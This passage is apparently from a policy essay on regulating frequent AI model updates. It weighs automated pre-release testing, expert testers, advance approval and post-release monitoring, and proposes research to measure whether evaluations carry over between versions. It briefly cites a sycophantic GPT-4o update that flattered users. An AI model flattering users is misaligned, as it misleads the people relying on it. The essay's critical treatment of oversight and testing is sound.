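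Automated testing of every version is affordable. If a version gives no harmful replies to 3,000 test prompts, the detection formula gives 95 per cent confidence that it does so less than once in a thousand similar prompts. Generating 3,000 replies of 500 tokens each costs $4.50 at $3 per million tokens. Establishing a rate below one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take 300,000 prompts, and generating the replies would cost $450. Judging the replies adds to the cost, but a company that releases a new version every five hours could still run such tests each time.

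Expert testers can't keep up with that pace, but they sometimes find problems that automated tests miss, as they did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A rule that required only automated tests would probably have allowed that update.

Supporters of advance approval argue that slow reviews are also dangerous. If every change needed weeks of testing, a provider that discovered a fault would have to keep the faulty version in service or shut the service down. Monitoring can also reveal problems that no test anticipated, as when Cursor noticed that its coding agent was making fewer edits. Each version of Cursor's edit-suggestion model handles about 30 million requests, so a fault that affects one request in 100,000 would occur about 300 times. That may be enough for the company to notice the fault, but only after it has affected users.

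A plan for advance approval should also limit the number of attempts at the acceptance test or require fresh questions. If a bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries 20 bad versions has a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The plan should compare each new version with the one the regulator approved, not just with its predecessor, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.

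The choice should depend on how serious the possible harm is and how quickly someone would notice it. For code suggestions that a programmer reviews, advance approval with monitoring seems reasonable, because users reject bad suggestions and the provider can restore the old version. Monitoring is a weak safeguard when a single failure could be disastrous, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, or when failures stay hidden for a long time, as with a scan reader that misses early tumours. In those cases the provider should test each version before release, even if this means fewer updates.

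### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could measure how well evaluations carry over by running the same full set of tests on many pairs of consecutive versions and counting how often the older result would have misled a customer. They should report the results separately for compression, new system prompts, small fine-tunes and training on user feedback. If none of 300 randomly chosen updates of one kind changed a result by more than an agreed margin, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in a hundred such updates would. Advance approval would then be easy to defend for that kind of update. Outsiders rarely have access to enough versions of a closed model, so providers would have to supply them.

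Companies could also test their monitoring by planting harmless faults in a small share of live traffic and recording how long their staff took to find them. The FDA's experience may offer evidence from actual use. Researchers could compare how often devices malfunctioned after changes made under an approved plan with how often they malfunctioned after changes the agency reviewed one by one. They would need to account for the fact that manufacturers probably choose the safer changes for their plans.
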